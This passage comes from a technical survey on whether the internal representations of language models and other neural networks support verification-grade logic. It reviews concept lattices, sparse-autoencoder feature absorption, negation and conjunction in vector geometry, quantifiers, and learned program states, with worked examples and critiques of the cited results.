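If a specification says that a car must brake for every animal, the verifier needs a guarantee that whatever counts as a dog also counts as an animal. Two separate probes do not provide this. Each has its own direction and threshold, and unless the two directions are the same, some vectors meet the condition for "dog" (w₁·h > t₁) but not the condition for "animal" (w₂·h > t₂). The order may still hold for every vector the model produces, but that depends on the data and has to be checked.

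### Formal Concept Analysis

Formal Concept Analysis is a mathematical theory that derives an order among concepts from a table of objects and attributes.

| | animal | mammal | flies | swims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | yes | yes | no | yes |
| eagle | yes | no | yes | no |
| trout | yes | no | no | yes |
| bat | yes | yes | yes | no |

The theory uses two operations, both written with a prime. For a set of objects A, A′ is the set of attributes that all of them share. For a set of attributes B, B′ is the set of objects that have all of them. Starting from "flies" and applying both operations gives

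{flies}′ = {eagle, bat}

{eagle, bat}′ = {animal, flies}

The round trip added "animal" because everything in the table that flies is also an animal. A second round trip adds nothing, and mathematicians call the result the closure of {flies}. The implication holds only for the objects in the table. If the table also had a row for an aeroplane, the closure of {flies} would be {flies} alone.

A formal concept is a set of objects and a set of attributes that determine each other in this way. The table has seven such concepts. The concept of animals is at the top and covers all four objects. The mammals (dog and bat), the fliers (eagle and bat) and the swimmers (dog and trout) are directly below it. The swimming mammal (dog) is below both the mammals and the swimmers, and the flying mammal (bat) is below both the mammals and the fliers. The bottom concept has all four attributes and no objects.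 The eagle has no concept of its own because the bat has every attribute that the eagle has.

The nearest common specialisation of two concepts, called their meet, contains the objects that belong to both. The meet of mammals and fliers contains only the bat. The nearest common generalisation, called their join, contains every object that has all the attributes the two concepts share. Mammals and fliers share only "animal", so their join includes the trout, which is neither. A join can be broader than the two concepts combined because it is defined only by the attributes in the table.

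### From directions to a lattice

An earlier geometric account of hierarchy, by Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe, Yibo Jiang and Victor Veitch, did not use such a table. According to the summary in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, they represented categories as regions such as polytopes, which have flat sides, and showed that semantic hierarchy corresponds to orthogonality. Suppose that "animal" has the vector (1, 0) and "mammal" has (1, 1). The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, 1), at right angles to "animal". What makes an animal a mammal is then independent of what makes it an animal. The earlier cautions about reading meaning into right angles apply here too.

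Bo Xiong, who wrote the lattice paper, objects that this account defines a category only by its members, which makes it hard to see how categories combine. For example, it defines "animal" as a set of words such as "predator", "bird" and "dog". Xiong's alternative starts from attributes and has four steps.

1. Find a direction for each attribute, such as "flies", from words for things that fly and words for things that do not. It is the usual difference between averages, rescaled to give less weight to directions in which the vectors vary widely anyway: d = (Σ₊ + Σ₋ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages, Σ₊ and Σ₋ measure the spread of each group, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable.
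2. Set the threshold τ halfway between the average scores of the two groups. The attribute now holds on a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary.
3. Test every object against every attribute. This gives a table of yes and no, like the one for the four animals.
4. Apply Formal Concept Analysis to the table to get a lattice.

A concept with several attributes corresponds to the region where the attributes' half-spaces overlap. Adding an attribute never enlarges this region, so "flies and hunts" always lies inside "flies". This avoids the problem with parallel directions, because "bird of prey" no longer has a separate boundary that could extend outside "flies".

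Because real attributes rarely separate perfectly, Xiong also gives a graded version. An object with vector v has the attribute with probability σ(α(v·d − τ)). Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets how sharp the boundary is. The table has a "yes" wherever this probability is at least δ. Xiong's main theorem is that the result is a complete lattice for any δ.

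### The tests on WordNet

To compare two concepts directly, Xiong gives each one a profile π, which lists its average score on every attribute direction, rescaled to length 1. The degree to which A falls under B is then

Inclusion(A ⊑ B) = Σ φ(π_B(m))·σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m))

where the sums run over all attributes m, and φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ) gives more weight to the attributes that are strong in B. The score is high if A has the attributes that matter for B.

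Suppose the only attributes are "has fur" and "barks", and "dog" has the profile (0.6, 0.8) while "mammal" has (0.8, −0.6). The score for "dogs are mammals" is 0.66, which is correctly higher than the 0.51 for "mammals are dogs". But "mammals are mammals" scores only 0.60, less than "dogs are mammals", whereas in a true order every concept falls fully under itself. The rescaling also keeps every profile value between −1 and 1, which limits the score to between 0.27 and 0.73, so the score can rank candidate relations but is not a degree of truth.

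Xiong tested this on WordNet, a database of English words with "is a" links, such as "dog" to "canine". The test covered five domains, ranging from events, with 1,009 objects, to plants, with 7,704. WordNet does not list attributes, so the language model GPT-4o proposed between 60 and 184 for each domain and filled in the table. The vectors came from three other language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each object, Xiong averaged the final-layer vectors of its synonyms, such as "German shepherd" and "alsatian".

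The table below gives the results for one of the three models, LLaMA 3.1. All figures are F1 scores in per cent, which combine the share of predictions that are correct with the share of correct answers that are found. The first column of numbers is for recovering the object-attribute table. The others are for predicting which concepts fall under which, using Xiong's directions, a simpler method based on averages, and random directions.

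| Domain | Attributes | Order: Xiong's directions | Order: averages | Order: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 77.1 | 66.7 | 47.3 |
| Plants | 82.4 | 70.4 | 63.8 | 47.6 |
| Food | 80.1 | 75.4 | 55.7 | 33.3 |
| Events | 71.5 | 68.3 | 59.1 | 50.2 |
| Cognition | 75.0 | 69.6 | 56.8 | 49.8 |

Gemma 7B did about as well. The third model, Mistral 7B, did worse. On plants, it scored 57.1 with Xiong's directions and 60.5 with averages, although the paper describes its method as consistently better. Xiong also compared LLaMA 3 models from 3 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models did only a little better on animals, plants and food, but considerably better on events and cognition. The weaker results on abstract concepts may therefore partly reflect the size of the models.

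For meet and join, Xiong sampled 200 pairs of concepts per domain and checked how highly the method ranked WordNet's answer. The method beat both baselines, with the largest gains in the physical domains. The individual examples are less convincing. For the join of "dog" and "wolf", the method ranks "predator", "animal" and "canine" highest, which is reasonable. A meet should contain only what falls under both concepts, but for the same pair the method gives "dog", "hound" and "puppy". For the meet of "horse" and "zebra" it gives "horse", "pony" and "stallion", though a pony is not a zebra. For "eagle" and "falcon" it returns "hawk" and "osprey", though no bird is both an eagle and a falcon. The meet lists seem to contain words that resemble both inputs.

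The formula may be part of the problem, because it appears to swap the meet and the join. For each attribute, it gives the meet the smaller of the two concepts' values and the join the larger. In the four-animal table, however, the meet of mammals and fliers is flying mammals, which have every attribute of both, so the meet should get the larger value. The paper's earlier definition of the meet is correct, and it is unclear how much the formula affected the results.

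### What any table guarantees

Xiong's theorem holds for any table, so it doesn't show anything specific to language models. If we filled in the four-animal table by tossing a coin, Formal Concept Analysis would still produce a complete lattice, in which every two concepts have a meet and a join. The proof uses the vectors only to fill in the table and then relies on standard results. The random directions in the experiment also induce a lattice, but it predicts WordNet's order only about as well as guessing.

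A direction and a threshold can recover many attributes, and the resulting order agrees with WordNet well above chance, but these findings are limited. The correct answers for the attributes came from another language model, so part of the agreement could reflect associations that language models share. The vectors also represent words in isolation, and context can change a direction's reading considerably, as it did for the factuality direction in Gemma 3.

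Learned features can suggest an order between concepts that have none. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, trained sparse autoencoders on 12 overlapping clusters of points in a plane, none of them more general than another. For each cluster, they found the features active on all its points, then the region where those features are all active. For clusters near the centre, this region covered 92–95% of the neighbouring clusters further out. The regions for the outer clusters covered 70–73% of their neighbours nearer the centre. Someone who saw only the features might conclude that the inner clusters were more general concepts, but the pattern came from the shape of the regions that the autoencoders learned.

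A single error can also break an exact implication. If a probe misses "animal" for the bat and gets every other cell of the table right, "everything that flies is an animal" is no longer true in the table. If a concept has 1,000 members and the probe has an independent 1% chance of missing a general attribute on each, the probability that the attribute holds for all of them in the table is about 0.00004. The table would still define a lattice, but most of the implications that make the lattice useful would be lost.

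### Mapping human concepts to features

Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared human concepts with the features of 36 sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. Their table had tokens as objects and features as attributes, and it marked which features were active on each token. They chose 1,628 human concepts, most of which concern spelling. The order of the spelling concepts is indisputable, since every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". They also included 16 word lists, such as weekdays and months, and a few broader groups, such as time.

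Under exact closure, a feature counts towards a concept only if it is active on all of the concept's tokens. In 96% of the nested pairs, no feature met this condition for the larger concept. Formal Concept Analysis then maps the larger concept to the top of the lattice, which covers all tokens, so the order holds only because everything lies below the top.

Zhang and colleagues therefore relaxed the rule and let a feature count if it was active on at least 70% of the concept's tokens. Requiring all such features to be active at once often excluded much of the concept, because each feature misses different tokens. So they represented each concept by only one of these features, the one active on the fewest tokens overall. They then examined 58,104 nested pairs of concepts. As a control, they replaced the smaller concept with a random part of the larger one.

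| Pair | Stays nested | Both get the same feature | Neither contains the other | Larger concept has no feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "st" within "s", and similar | 0.3% | 38.2% | 26.8% | 34.3% |
| Control: random part of the letter | 0.1% | 64.1% | 1.4% | 34.3% |
| Weekdays within time, and similar | 12.4% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 6.6% |
| Control: random part of the group | 0.8% | 79.0% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
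| All pairs, without controls | 0.8% | 39.4% | 29.3% | 30.1% |

The figure of 0.8% is weaker evidence against the human order than it appears. When two concepts get the same feature, the autoencoder has failed to distinguish them, but this does not contradict the order between them. In 78–98% of the pairs where the larger concept had a feature, at least 70% of the smaller concept's tokens activated it. The share of pairs in which neither feature contains the other is stronger evidence against the human order, because it far exceeds the control.

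The spelling examples show how this happens. The feature that best covers the letter b is also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it means something like "b near the start". The feature for w is also active on many tokens whose second letter is w. Tokens that start with "tw" therefore fall under both t and w, and since the w feature is active on fewer tokens, "tw" ends up under w. A lattice allows two parents, as it does for the bat, but these are not the human concept's parents. Weekdays have their own feature, but it usually lies outside the feature for time.

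Mapping a human concept to its feature and back was also unreliable. Under the same 70% rule, a feature maps back to the smallest human concept that contains most of its tokens. The result was broader than the original concept in 37.5% of cases and never narrower. Only 0.3% of concepts came back unchanged. A verifier who proved something about the feature for "st" might instead have proved it about "s", or about a set that no human concept matches.

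The features that autoencoders learn do have some order from general to specific. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs in which one feature was active on at least 70% of the tokens where the other was active. To test the pairs, they had a language model write a short rule for each feature and apply it to new tokens. When the broader feature was active on fewer than 1% of all tokens, 70% of the pairs passed as a kind and its subkind. For example, features for Reuters and CNN fell under one for news media. But that sample had only 40 pairs, and 87% of the narrower features fall under a feature that is active on more than 10% of tokens. Only 3% of such pairs passed the test.

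The directions of a narrower feature and the broader one above it are nearly perpendicular. Thresholds along non-parallel directions cannot be nested across the whole representation space, so where the narrower feature is active only on tokens that also activate the broader one, this is because of which tokens occur. The order could therefore fail on inputs unlike those in the sample.

### Feature absorption

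Sparse autoencoders sometimes break this order. Ideally, a token such as "stasis" activates one feature for "starts with s" and another for "starts with st". But training penalises activity, and the penalty is larger for two active features than for one. Suppose the token's vector is d₁ + d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the directions of the two features. If the dictionary contains d₁ + d₂ as a single entry, one feature can reproduce the vector exactly, and the "starts with s" feature can remain inactive. This is the usual explanation of feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one.

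The predicate "starts with s" then has exceptions that are missing from its label. It holds for most words that start with s but fails for "stasis". If we read the features as predicates, "starts with st" is true of "stasis" while "starts with s" is false, which contradicts the implication that the order is supposed to guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues traced one such case in an autoencoder with about 4,000 features, of which 40 are active on each token. Its feature for s was inactive on 682 of the test tokens that start with s. Absorption accounted for 486 of these, and a single "st" feature accounted for 306. However, only 56% of the tokens that activate the "st" feature start with s. The others contain "st" elsewhere, as in "isStatic" and "RestController", so the feature is not a subkind of "starts with s". Some tokens fit both features, but only one of the two is active on them. Across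 31 autoencoders, none of the 7,067 absorbing features was a subkind of the feature it replaced.

Allowing more features to be active reduces absorption but also makes the features less specific. For autoencoders with about 65,000 features, Zhang and colleagues report the following averages over the 26 letters.

| Active features per token | Letter's feature is active when a narrower one is | Share of its tokens that start with the letter | Letters for which it covers at least half the tokens |
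|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 80% | 0.3 |
| 160 | 91% | 42% | 1.0 |
| 640 | 99% | 16% | 8.9 |

With 640 active features, the order almost always holds, but the feature that should represent s is also active on most tokens for several other letters. The implication "if st, then s" is easy to satisfy when "s" is true of nearly everything, as it was at the top of the lattice.

These failures do not show that the language model itself lacks the order. In the absorbed cases, a probe could still detect from the model's representation that the token starts with s. These autoencoders also keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. With a limit of 20, the missing letter feature had a positive score in 85–96% of the cases where only a narrower feature was active, but the autoencoder discarded it because other features scored higher. Because the letter information was still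 available, these failures conflict less with Xiong's results, which come from directions fitted to labelled examples and concern meaning rather than spelling. Verification should not rely on which sparse features are active to establish an order between concepts.

### Order in a model's outputs

The order between concepts can also show up in a model's mistakes. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) assume in *Abstraction Alignment* that a model which has learned human categories will mostly confuse things within the same category. They take an existing graph of concepts from experts or dictionaries, attach the model's possible answers to the most specific concepts, and add up the probabilities from specific to general, so that the probability of "tree" is the sum of the probabilities of the individual kinds of tree.

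Their main measure is how much uncertainty disappears one level up in the human hierarchy of categories. Suppose a model divides its probability for an image 60/20/20 among three kinds of tree. The entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is 0.95 for the kinds of tree but 0 one level up, where all the probability belongs to "tree", so the human category explains the confusion. If the model divides its probability the same way among an elephant, a mushroom and a chair, the entropy is still 0.95 one level up, so the human categories don't explain the confusion.

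Boggust and colleagues applied this method to a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of low-resolution pictures whose 100 classes are grouped into broader categories. Most of the classifier's mistakes did not follow these human categories. It seemed to group images by visual properties such as colour. For one image, its prediction was split between shark, whale and dolphin. The human categories separate the shark, which is a fish, from the other two, but the confusion is understandable in a blurred image. Medical experts also used the method to examine a set of clinical records. They found that the records' labels did not always follow the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and that some of the discrepancies pointed to known problems in the classification itself.

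This is evidence about similarity more than about implication. A model can confuse oaks with maples because they look alike, without having any representation of "tree". Part of the order is also automatic, because the probability of "tree" is a sum that includes the probability of "oak" and so can never be lower, however badly the model performs. The method also uses only the model's outputs, as a stand-in for its internal representations.

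### Training on a given lattice

Researchers can also impose an order between concepts during training, rather than look for one in a finished network. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) does this with image classifiers that must predict named attributes before they predict a class. The method builds a lattice from a table of classes and attributes, then trains earlier parts of the network on the lattice's general levels and later parts on its specific ones. An early stage might use "whiskers" and "fur" to narrow the options to cat, dog, lion and tiger, and a later stage might use "domesticated" to narrow them to cat and dog. Each stage multiplies its class scores by a factor between 0 and 1 from the previous stage, so a class that the network has ruled out rarely returns.

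They matched each depth of the network to a level of the lattice by clustering the vectors at that depth and counting how many classes a typical cluster contained. They matched depths whose clusters mixed many classes to general levels, whose concepts also cover many classes.

The method reached 91.9% accuracy on a set of 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 88.3% for a standard network that learns all attributes at one layer. It also beat the standard network on a set of animal photographs (92.1% to 90.4%) and on CIFAR-100 (79.5% to 76.6%). Images of the same class formed cleaner clusters throughout the network. But a different attribute-based method was the most accurate on the animal photographs. On CIFAR-100, a simpler variant that stacked the lattice's attribute sets at the end of the network did better, at 82.4%.

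The choice of lattice also made little difference to accuracy. Vemuri and colleagues had GPT-4 write an alternative hierarchy from the same table, and the results were within about one percentage point on all three sets. But when they switched off 1% of the attributes at random, accuracy on the ImageNet classes fell from 91.9% to 60.6% with the formal lattice, and only from 91.5% to 89.2% with GPT-4's hierarchy. They consider the large drop a good sign because it suggests that the network bases its answers on the named attributes and not on other information. It also means that a few wrong attributes can greatly reduce accuracy. On the animal photographs, the only set with attributes from human experts, both networks lost less than one point.

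Vemuri and colleagues also prove that, if the training error is small, training on the lattice makes violations of the order much less likely than training on random groups of classes. The comparison is lenient, since random groups need not be nested. The theorem only bounds the probability of a violation, so a network can still accept "cat" at a late stage after rejecting every group of animals that contains cats.

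A designer who needs the order to hold in every case can compute the general concept from the specific ones, as Boggust and colleagues do when they add up probabilities. If the network computes "animal" as "dog or cat or horse", everything it recognises as a dog also counts as an animal. The car in the specification would then brake for every dog that the network recognises. It would not brake for a deer, which is missing from the list, or for a dog that the network misclassifies as a rubbish bag.

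## Negation, conjunction and quantifiers

A rule like "dog or cat or horse" combines predicates with a connective, and most specifications also need "and" (∧) and "not" (¬). Model checkers, for instance, usually negate a specification and search for a run that satisfies the negation. For □(pedestrian → ◇ stopped), the negation is

◇(pedestrian ∧ □ ¬stopped)

which is true of runs where the car never stops for a pedestrian. If some states count as neither "stopped" nor "not stopped", a car could stay in such states forever and the search would not report it.

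Proofs rely on connectives obeying exact laws, including these four:

| Law | What a proof uses it for |
|---|---|
| not (not p) = p | Removing a double negation |
| p and p = p | Using an assumption more than once |
| not (p and q) = (not p) or (not q) | Negating a specification with several parts |
| p = (p and q) or (p and not q) | Splitting a proof into cases |

Truth values obey all four. Whether vectors do depends on which geometric operation stands in for each connective.

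### Adding and subtracting vectors

The simplest candidate for representing "and" is vector addition. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tests whether concepts extracted from a model combine this way. If they do, adding CLIP's vectors for "white birds" and "small birds" should give a vector that picks out small white birds.

They first averaged CLIP's vectors over labelled examples of each concept. These averages combined almost perfectly for synthetic pictures of coloured shapes. On bird photographs, the readings for two concepts predicted their combination with a mean average precision of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. Most of the common methods they tried for finding concepts without labels scored between 0.63 and 0.66 on the birds, compared with 0.45 for random directions. A method could also detect individual concepts well and still fail to combine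 them, so concepts need to be tested in combination as well as one at a time.

Stein and colleagues noticed that labelled concepts from different attributes, such as "red" and "sphere", had nearly perpendicular directions, while "red" and "blue" did not. Their method enforces this pattern by finding a subspace in which the data form clear clusters, taking the cluster centres as concepts, removing that subspace and repeating. It recovered the colours and shapes almost exactly but scored only 0.65 on the birds, no better than the older methods. More recent proposals, including Xiong's lattice and the subspace embeddings described below, intersect regions instead of adding vectors.

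Addition also has a logical flaw that better extraction can't fix. Let r be the vector for "red" and s the vector for "round", and let negation be a change of sign, so that "not red" is −r. By the third law, "red or round" is the negation of "not red and not round", which gives

−((−r) + (−s)) = r + s

This sum is also the vector for "red and round", so "and" and "or" are the same operation. Averaging the vectors instead of adding them has the same problem.

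### The incompatibility of linear conjunction and negation

Multiplication-like operations avoid this flaw but have another. Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) prove this in *Dynamics Reveals Structure* for updates to a model's parameters, such as edits that correct a fact. Each statement q has a score, such as the log-probability the model gives the right answer. Its feature φ_q is the score's gradient, which measures how much the score changes when each parameter changes slightly. A small update Δθ therefore changes the score by about φ_q·Δθ.

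An update that makes a statement more likely should make its negation less likely by the same amount. For this to hold for every update, the feature of "not q" must be −φ_q. Chang and colleagues also require the feature of "p and q" to be some function F of the features of p and q.

Their main assumption concerns statements whose features are linearly related. If φ_a + φ_b = φ_c, then any small update changes the score of c by the sum of its changes to the scores of a and b. They require the same relation to hold after adding "and q" to all three statements, because otherwise "and" would depend on differences that no small update can reveal. It follows that F is bilinear, meaning that, like a product, it is linear in each input when the other is fixed.

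Now take any statement p with feature φ. Since "p and p" is just p,

F(φ, φ) = φ

The same law applied to "not p" gives

F(−φ, −φ) = −φ

But in a bilinear function the two minus signs cancel:

F(−φ, −φ) = (−1)(−1)F(φ, φ) = φ

So φ = −φ, which requires φ = 0. Every statement would then have the same feature, and no small update could change any score.

Allowing a small error in negation does little to reconcile the laws. Let the feature of "not p" differ from −φ by at most a fraction ε of φ's length, and let M be the most that F can stretch a pair of unit vectors. The laws can then hold together only if 2 ≤ ε(1 + 2M + Mε). For M = 1, ε must be at least 0.56. A larger M permits a smaller error (about 0.09 for M = 10), but then F greatly magnifies small differences between its inputs.

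Existing models do not meet even the condition for negation. Chang and colleagues compared gradients for 410 pairs of prompts such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not". The cosine between the two gradients should be −1, but it averaged between 0.62 and 0.86 in three language models. The test may exaggerate the problem, because the score for both prompts is the log-probability of the same word, "Paris" in this example. The gradients cover only the last layers, where raising that word's probability probably requires similar changes for both prompts.

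The theorem is about gradients, so it does not directly apply to concept directions. The last few algebraic steps work for any vectors, so if "not red" is the opposite of "red", no bilinear operation can serve as "and". However, the theorem requires bilinearity because small updates act linearly, whereas a network's layers are nonlinear. Suppose a network computes a value for each concept, +1 for true and −1 for false. It can use the smaller of two values for "and" and a change of sign for "not", and these satisfy all four laws. The smaller of a and b is a − max(0, a − b), which standard network layers can compute exactly. With 1 and 0 as the values, a product also works for "and", but "not a" becomes 1 − a, which isn't a change of sign.

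Chang and colleagues likewise accept that a fixed network may represent logic coherently, but their result suggests that this coherence may not survive fine-tuning or editing. A developer who has checked that a model's readings for "vehicle", "parked" and "parked vehicle" are logically consistent would need to repeat the check after each update.

### Half-spaces

As in Xiong's lattice, a probe with a threshold defines a half-space. Its complement is also a half-space, so negation only reverses the inequality. If "red" is w·h > t, then "not red" is w·h ≤ t, and every vector satisfies exactly one of the two.

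A single linear probe cannot always compute the conjunction of two concepts exactly over the whole plane, even when each concept has a perfect linear probe. Suppose "red" means x > 1 and "round" means y > 1, so that "red and round" is a corner of the plane. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are outside the corner, but the point halfway between them, (2, 2), is inside. A linear probe that classifies the first two points as outside must also classify their midpoint as outside, because everything between two points on one side of a flat boundary is on that side too.

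The remedy is to keep both probes and combine their truth values. The resulting regions are finite unions and intersections of half-spaces. They satisfy all the Boolean laws because they are ordinary sets, but these laws, like Xiong's theorem, hold even for meaningless probes. As in predicate abstraction, n probes can produce up to 2ⁿ pieces. Combining probes is still the most practical of the geometric options for verification.

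Negation also complicates soundness. Suppose a probe detects every pedestrian but sometimes mistakes a lamp post for one. The probe soundly covers "pedestrian", but its complement does not cover "no pedestrian", because it leaves out the scenes with misclassified lamp posts. A sound treatment needs two overlapping regions, one for "possibly a pedestrian" and one for "possibly no pedestrian", and a proof has to consider both possibilities where they overlap. A wider overlap will lead to more false alarms from the verifier.

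### Subspaces and boxes

Another option is to represent each concept as a subspace, which is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the origin. Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2026), in *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, train models to produce such representations. "And" is the intersection of two subspaces, "or" is the smallest subspace containing both, and "not" is everything perpendicular to a subspace.

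In their example, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are perpendicular directions. "Man on a boat" is the plane through x₁ and x₂, and "is fishing" is the plane through x₁ and x₃. The planes meet in the line along x₁, which represents a man fishing on a boat. The complement of "man on a boat" is the line along x₃. More general concepts have more dimensions, so the effective dimension rises from "A red car drives down the street" to "A vehicle is on the road" to "A vehicle".

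Unlike half-spaces, subspaces are closed under all three operations, but they break the distributive law, which expands "p and (q or r)" into "(p and q) or (p and r)". In the plane, let the horizontal axis be "dog", so that the vertical axis is "not dog", and let the diagonal line between them be "animal".

- "Dog or not dog" is the whole plane, so "animal and (dog or not dog)" is the diagonal.
- "Animal and dog" is the point where the diagonal meets the horizontal axis, which is the origin.
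- "Animal and not dog" is also the origin, so "(animal and dog) or (animal and not dog)" is the origin as well.

The origin represents a contradiction. A verifier that split "animal" into dogs and other animals would find both cases impossible and conclude that there are no animals. The last of the four laws fails here.

The law does hold if every concept's subspace is spanned by axes from a single perpendicular set, as in the boat example. Each concept then amounts to a set of these axes, and the connectives follow the ordinary logic of sets. The diagonal breaks the law because it is at an angle to both axes.

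The trained system also departs from exact logic by using degrees of membership. A subspace's dimension is a whole number, so training cannot adjust it gradually. Moreira and colleagues therefore let each direction belong to a subspace to a degree between 0 and 1 and compute "and" by multiplying matrices. If a direction belongs to "dog" to degree 0.8, it belongs to "dog and dog" to degree 0.64, whereas in exact logic the two would be equal. Moreira and colleagues describe the resulting logic as approximate.

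They tested it on 600 pairs of a scene and a compound statement, built from 150 scenes that a language model wrote. In one scene, two children sit on a red picnic blanket eating sandwiches. "People are eating, and people are not sitting directly on the grass" follows from this scene, while "People are eating, and people are not sitting on a blanket" contradicts it. All the systems were trained on about 550,000 sentence pairs with labels such as "entailment" and "contradiction", but none were trained on the compound statements. For ordinary vectors, "and" was computed by averaging and "not" by subtraction. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen statement that follows from its scene than to one that does not. Guessing would give 50%.

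| Representation | "A and B" | "A and not B" |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 83–91% | 49–69% |
| Boxes | 90–92% | not tested |
| Subspaces | 95–97% | 90–96% |

Box embeddings represent each sentence as a rectangular block with sides parallel to the axes. Where two boxes overlap, the shared region is also a box, but the region outside a box is not, so there was no negated box to test.

The poor score for vectors with "not" is mainly evidence against using subtraction to represent negation. It does not show that a language model fails to represent "People are not sitting on the grass" when it reads that sentence. The subspace results are impressive because the system had no training on negated combinations. But each test statement combined only two parts, so the tests could not expose the failure of the distributive law, which appears only in more complex formulas. The system was also trained specifically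 to produce these subspaces, so the results are not evidence that existing models contain them.

### How language models process "not"

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how existing models process "not" internally. They used 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and checked whether models preferred the right answer ("frog" for the first, "mammal" for the second). Six open-weight models were right on 92–97% of the positive prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones. In 95–98% of pairs, adding "not" did shift the model's preference toward the right answer, but often not enough for the model to prefer it.

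The models evidently process the negation, but attention, which moves information between tokens, then outweighs it. Zhou and colleagues found that attention in later layers promotes words associated with "amphibian" regardless of the "not". Blocking attention in those layers raised accuracy on negated prompts to 64–69%. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because they use the cut-off layer that worked best for each model on the same prompts.

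They then considered two ways a model might compute "not gas". It could suppress words related to gases, or construct a representation of the alternatives, such as solids. They found evidence of both in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Early layers bring information about "not" to the word "gas", and attention in the middle layers passes a combined representation to the end of the prompt. They interpreted this representation by finding which words it makes more or less likely. For "not gas", it made "solid" more likely, and for "not in Asia", it made "America" more likely.

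Another language model classified at least one of the promoted words as related to the negated phrase in more than 80% of examples. Suppressed words related to the original concept appeared in more than 30%. The criterion is lenient, because one related word among the top ten in any of nine layers was enough, but the evidence for construction also peaked at the layers that had the largest effect when disabled.

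Logical negation covers every alternative. "Not in Asia" includes Africa and Europe as well as America, and "not gas" includes liquids. A representation that promotes typical alternatives may be enough to complete a sentence, but a verifier that relied on it could miss the less typical ones.

Zhou and colleagues also found a direction that separates "Y" from "not Y" almost perfectly by layer 4 of Llama. They suggest that the vector for "not Y" may be roughly the vector for Y plus a vector n for "not". Addition alone cannot fully account for negation, because negating twice would give Y + 2n, whereas the first law requires Y.

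Negation also has to apply to the right part of a sentence, where it reverses the order between concepts. Falling off a racehorse implies falling off a horse, but not falling off a horse implies not falling off a racehorse. *ScoNe* (She et al., 2023) contains six versions of each of 1,202 such inferences, which vary in the number of negations and whether each one affects the inference.

InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, scored 89–99% with its best prompt when no negation affected the inference or when two negations cancelled out. It scored 69% when a single negation affected the inference, and below 50% when the sentence also contained an irrelevant negation. A program that ignored negation would succeed and fail on the same versions. But InstructGPT scored at least 92% when asked to complete a short story, so its failures depended partly on the format. DeBERTa, a smaller language model, scored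 100% on all six versions after training on similar examples.

She et al. give two programs that solve the task. One counts the effective negations and reverses the inference if there is exactly one. The other stores a truth value for each negation and reverses the inference if exactly one is true. Both give the same answers, so a perfect score is not enough to determine which, if either, a model implements, and finding out would require tests on its internals.

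### "All", "some" and "most"

In a scene with a fixed set of cubes, "all cubes are blue" means the first cube is blue and the second cube is blue, and so on. "Some cubes are blue" replaces each "and" with "or". "Most cubes are blue" requires comparing the number of blue cubes with the number of others. The three statements differ in how sensitive they are to errors. If all 20 cubes in a scene are blue and a probe misreads the color of one, "all cubes are blue" comes out false when computed from the probe's readings, while the other two statements still come out true.

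There is little evidence on how representations encode these words. Two recent studies are relevant, but both measure models' answers rather than their representations. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) has 840 questions about images and 900 about short texts, such as whether all the blocks on a table are red. The scenes vary in whether all or only some of the objects have the colour, so the questions can test whether a model distinguishes "all" from "some".

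*Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with people in several languages. "Many" and "some" were the hardest quantifiers for the models across languages, and the models did not match human behaviour in any language. Children usually master "some" before "most", but the models showed no advantage for "some". Because performance varied between languages, the study suggests that models represent quantifiers differently in each language. The variation could also come from shared representations that a model uses less reliably in some languages. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring the representations.

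This gap doesn't matter for some specifications. The model checker handles "always" by combining the truth values at each moment, so the network doesn't need to represent "all". "The car keeps its distance from every pedestrian in the image" is harder, because the checker can handle "every" in the same way only if it has a separate reading for each pedestrian.

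## Variables, roles and program states

To get a separate reading for each pedestrian, the checker has to track which pedestrian is where, and the concept "pedestrian" alone is not enough for that. Adding concept vectors together loses this kind of information. If a model represented a sentence as the sum of its concept vectors, "the car hits the bicycle" and "the bicycle hits the car" would have the same representation, because order doesn't affect a sum. Formal languages give each predicate fixed places, so hits(car, bicycle) and hits(bicycle, car) are different statements. Each place is a role, and whatever occupies it is its filler. Program variables work similarly. The states x = 3, y = 5 and x = 5, y = 3 contain the same names and numbers, but a program may behave quite differently in them.

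A model checker searches a transition system, which consists of states, labels that mark which predicates are true in each state, and steps from one state to the next. For the counter that adds 2, the states are the values of x, "odd" is a label, and the rule x := x + 2 determines the steps. Of these three parts, concept directions could at best supply the labels.

### Program states in a small Transformer

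Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, looked for program states. Their study was the first close match to an abstraction in the formal sense. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid with obstacles and markers. Their version has five operations: move one square forward (unless an obstacle is in the way), turn left, turn right, pick up a marker and put one down. It has no loops or conditions, so each operation leads to exactly one new state.

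The training set contained 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 operations. Each program came after five pairs of grids that showed a robot's world before and after the program ran, but not the grids in between. A Transformer with 350 million parameters learned to predict these texts token by token. After training, it could write a correct program for 92.4% of 10,000 new sets of grids.

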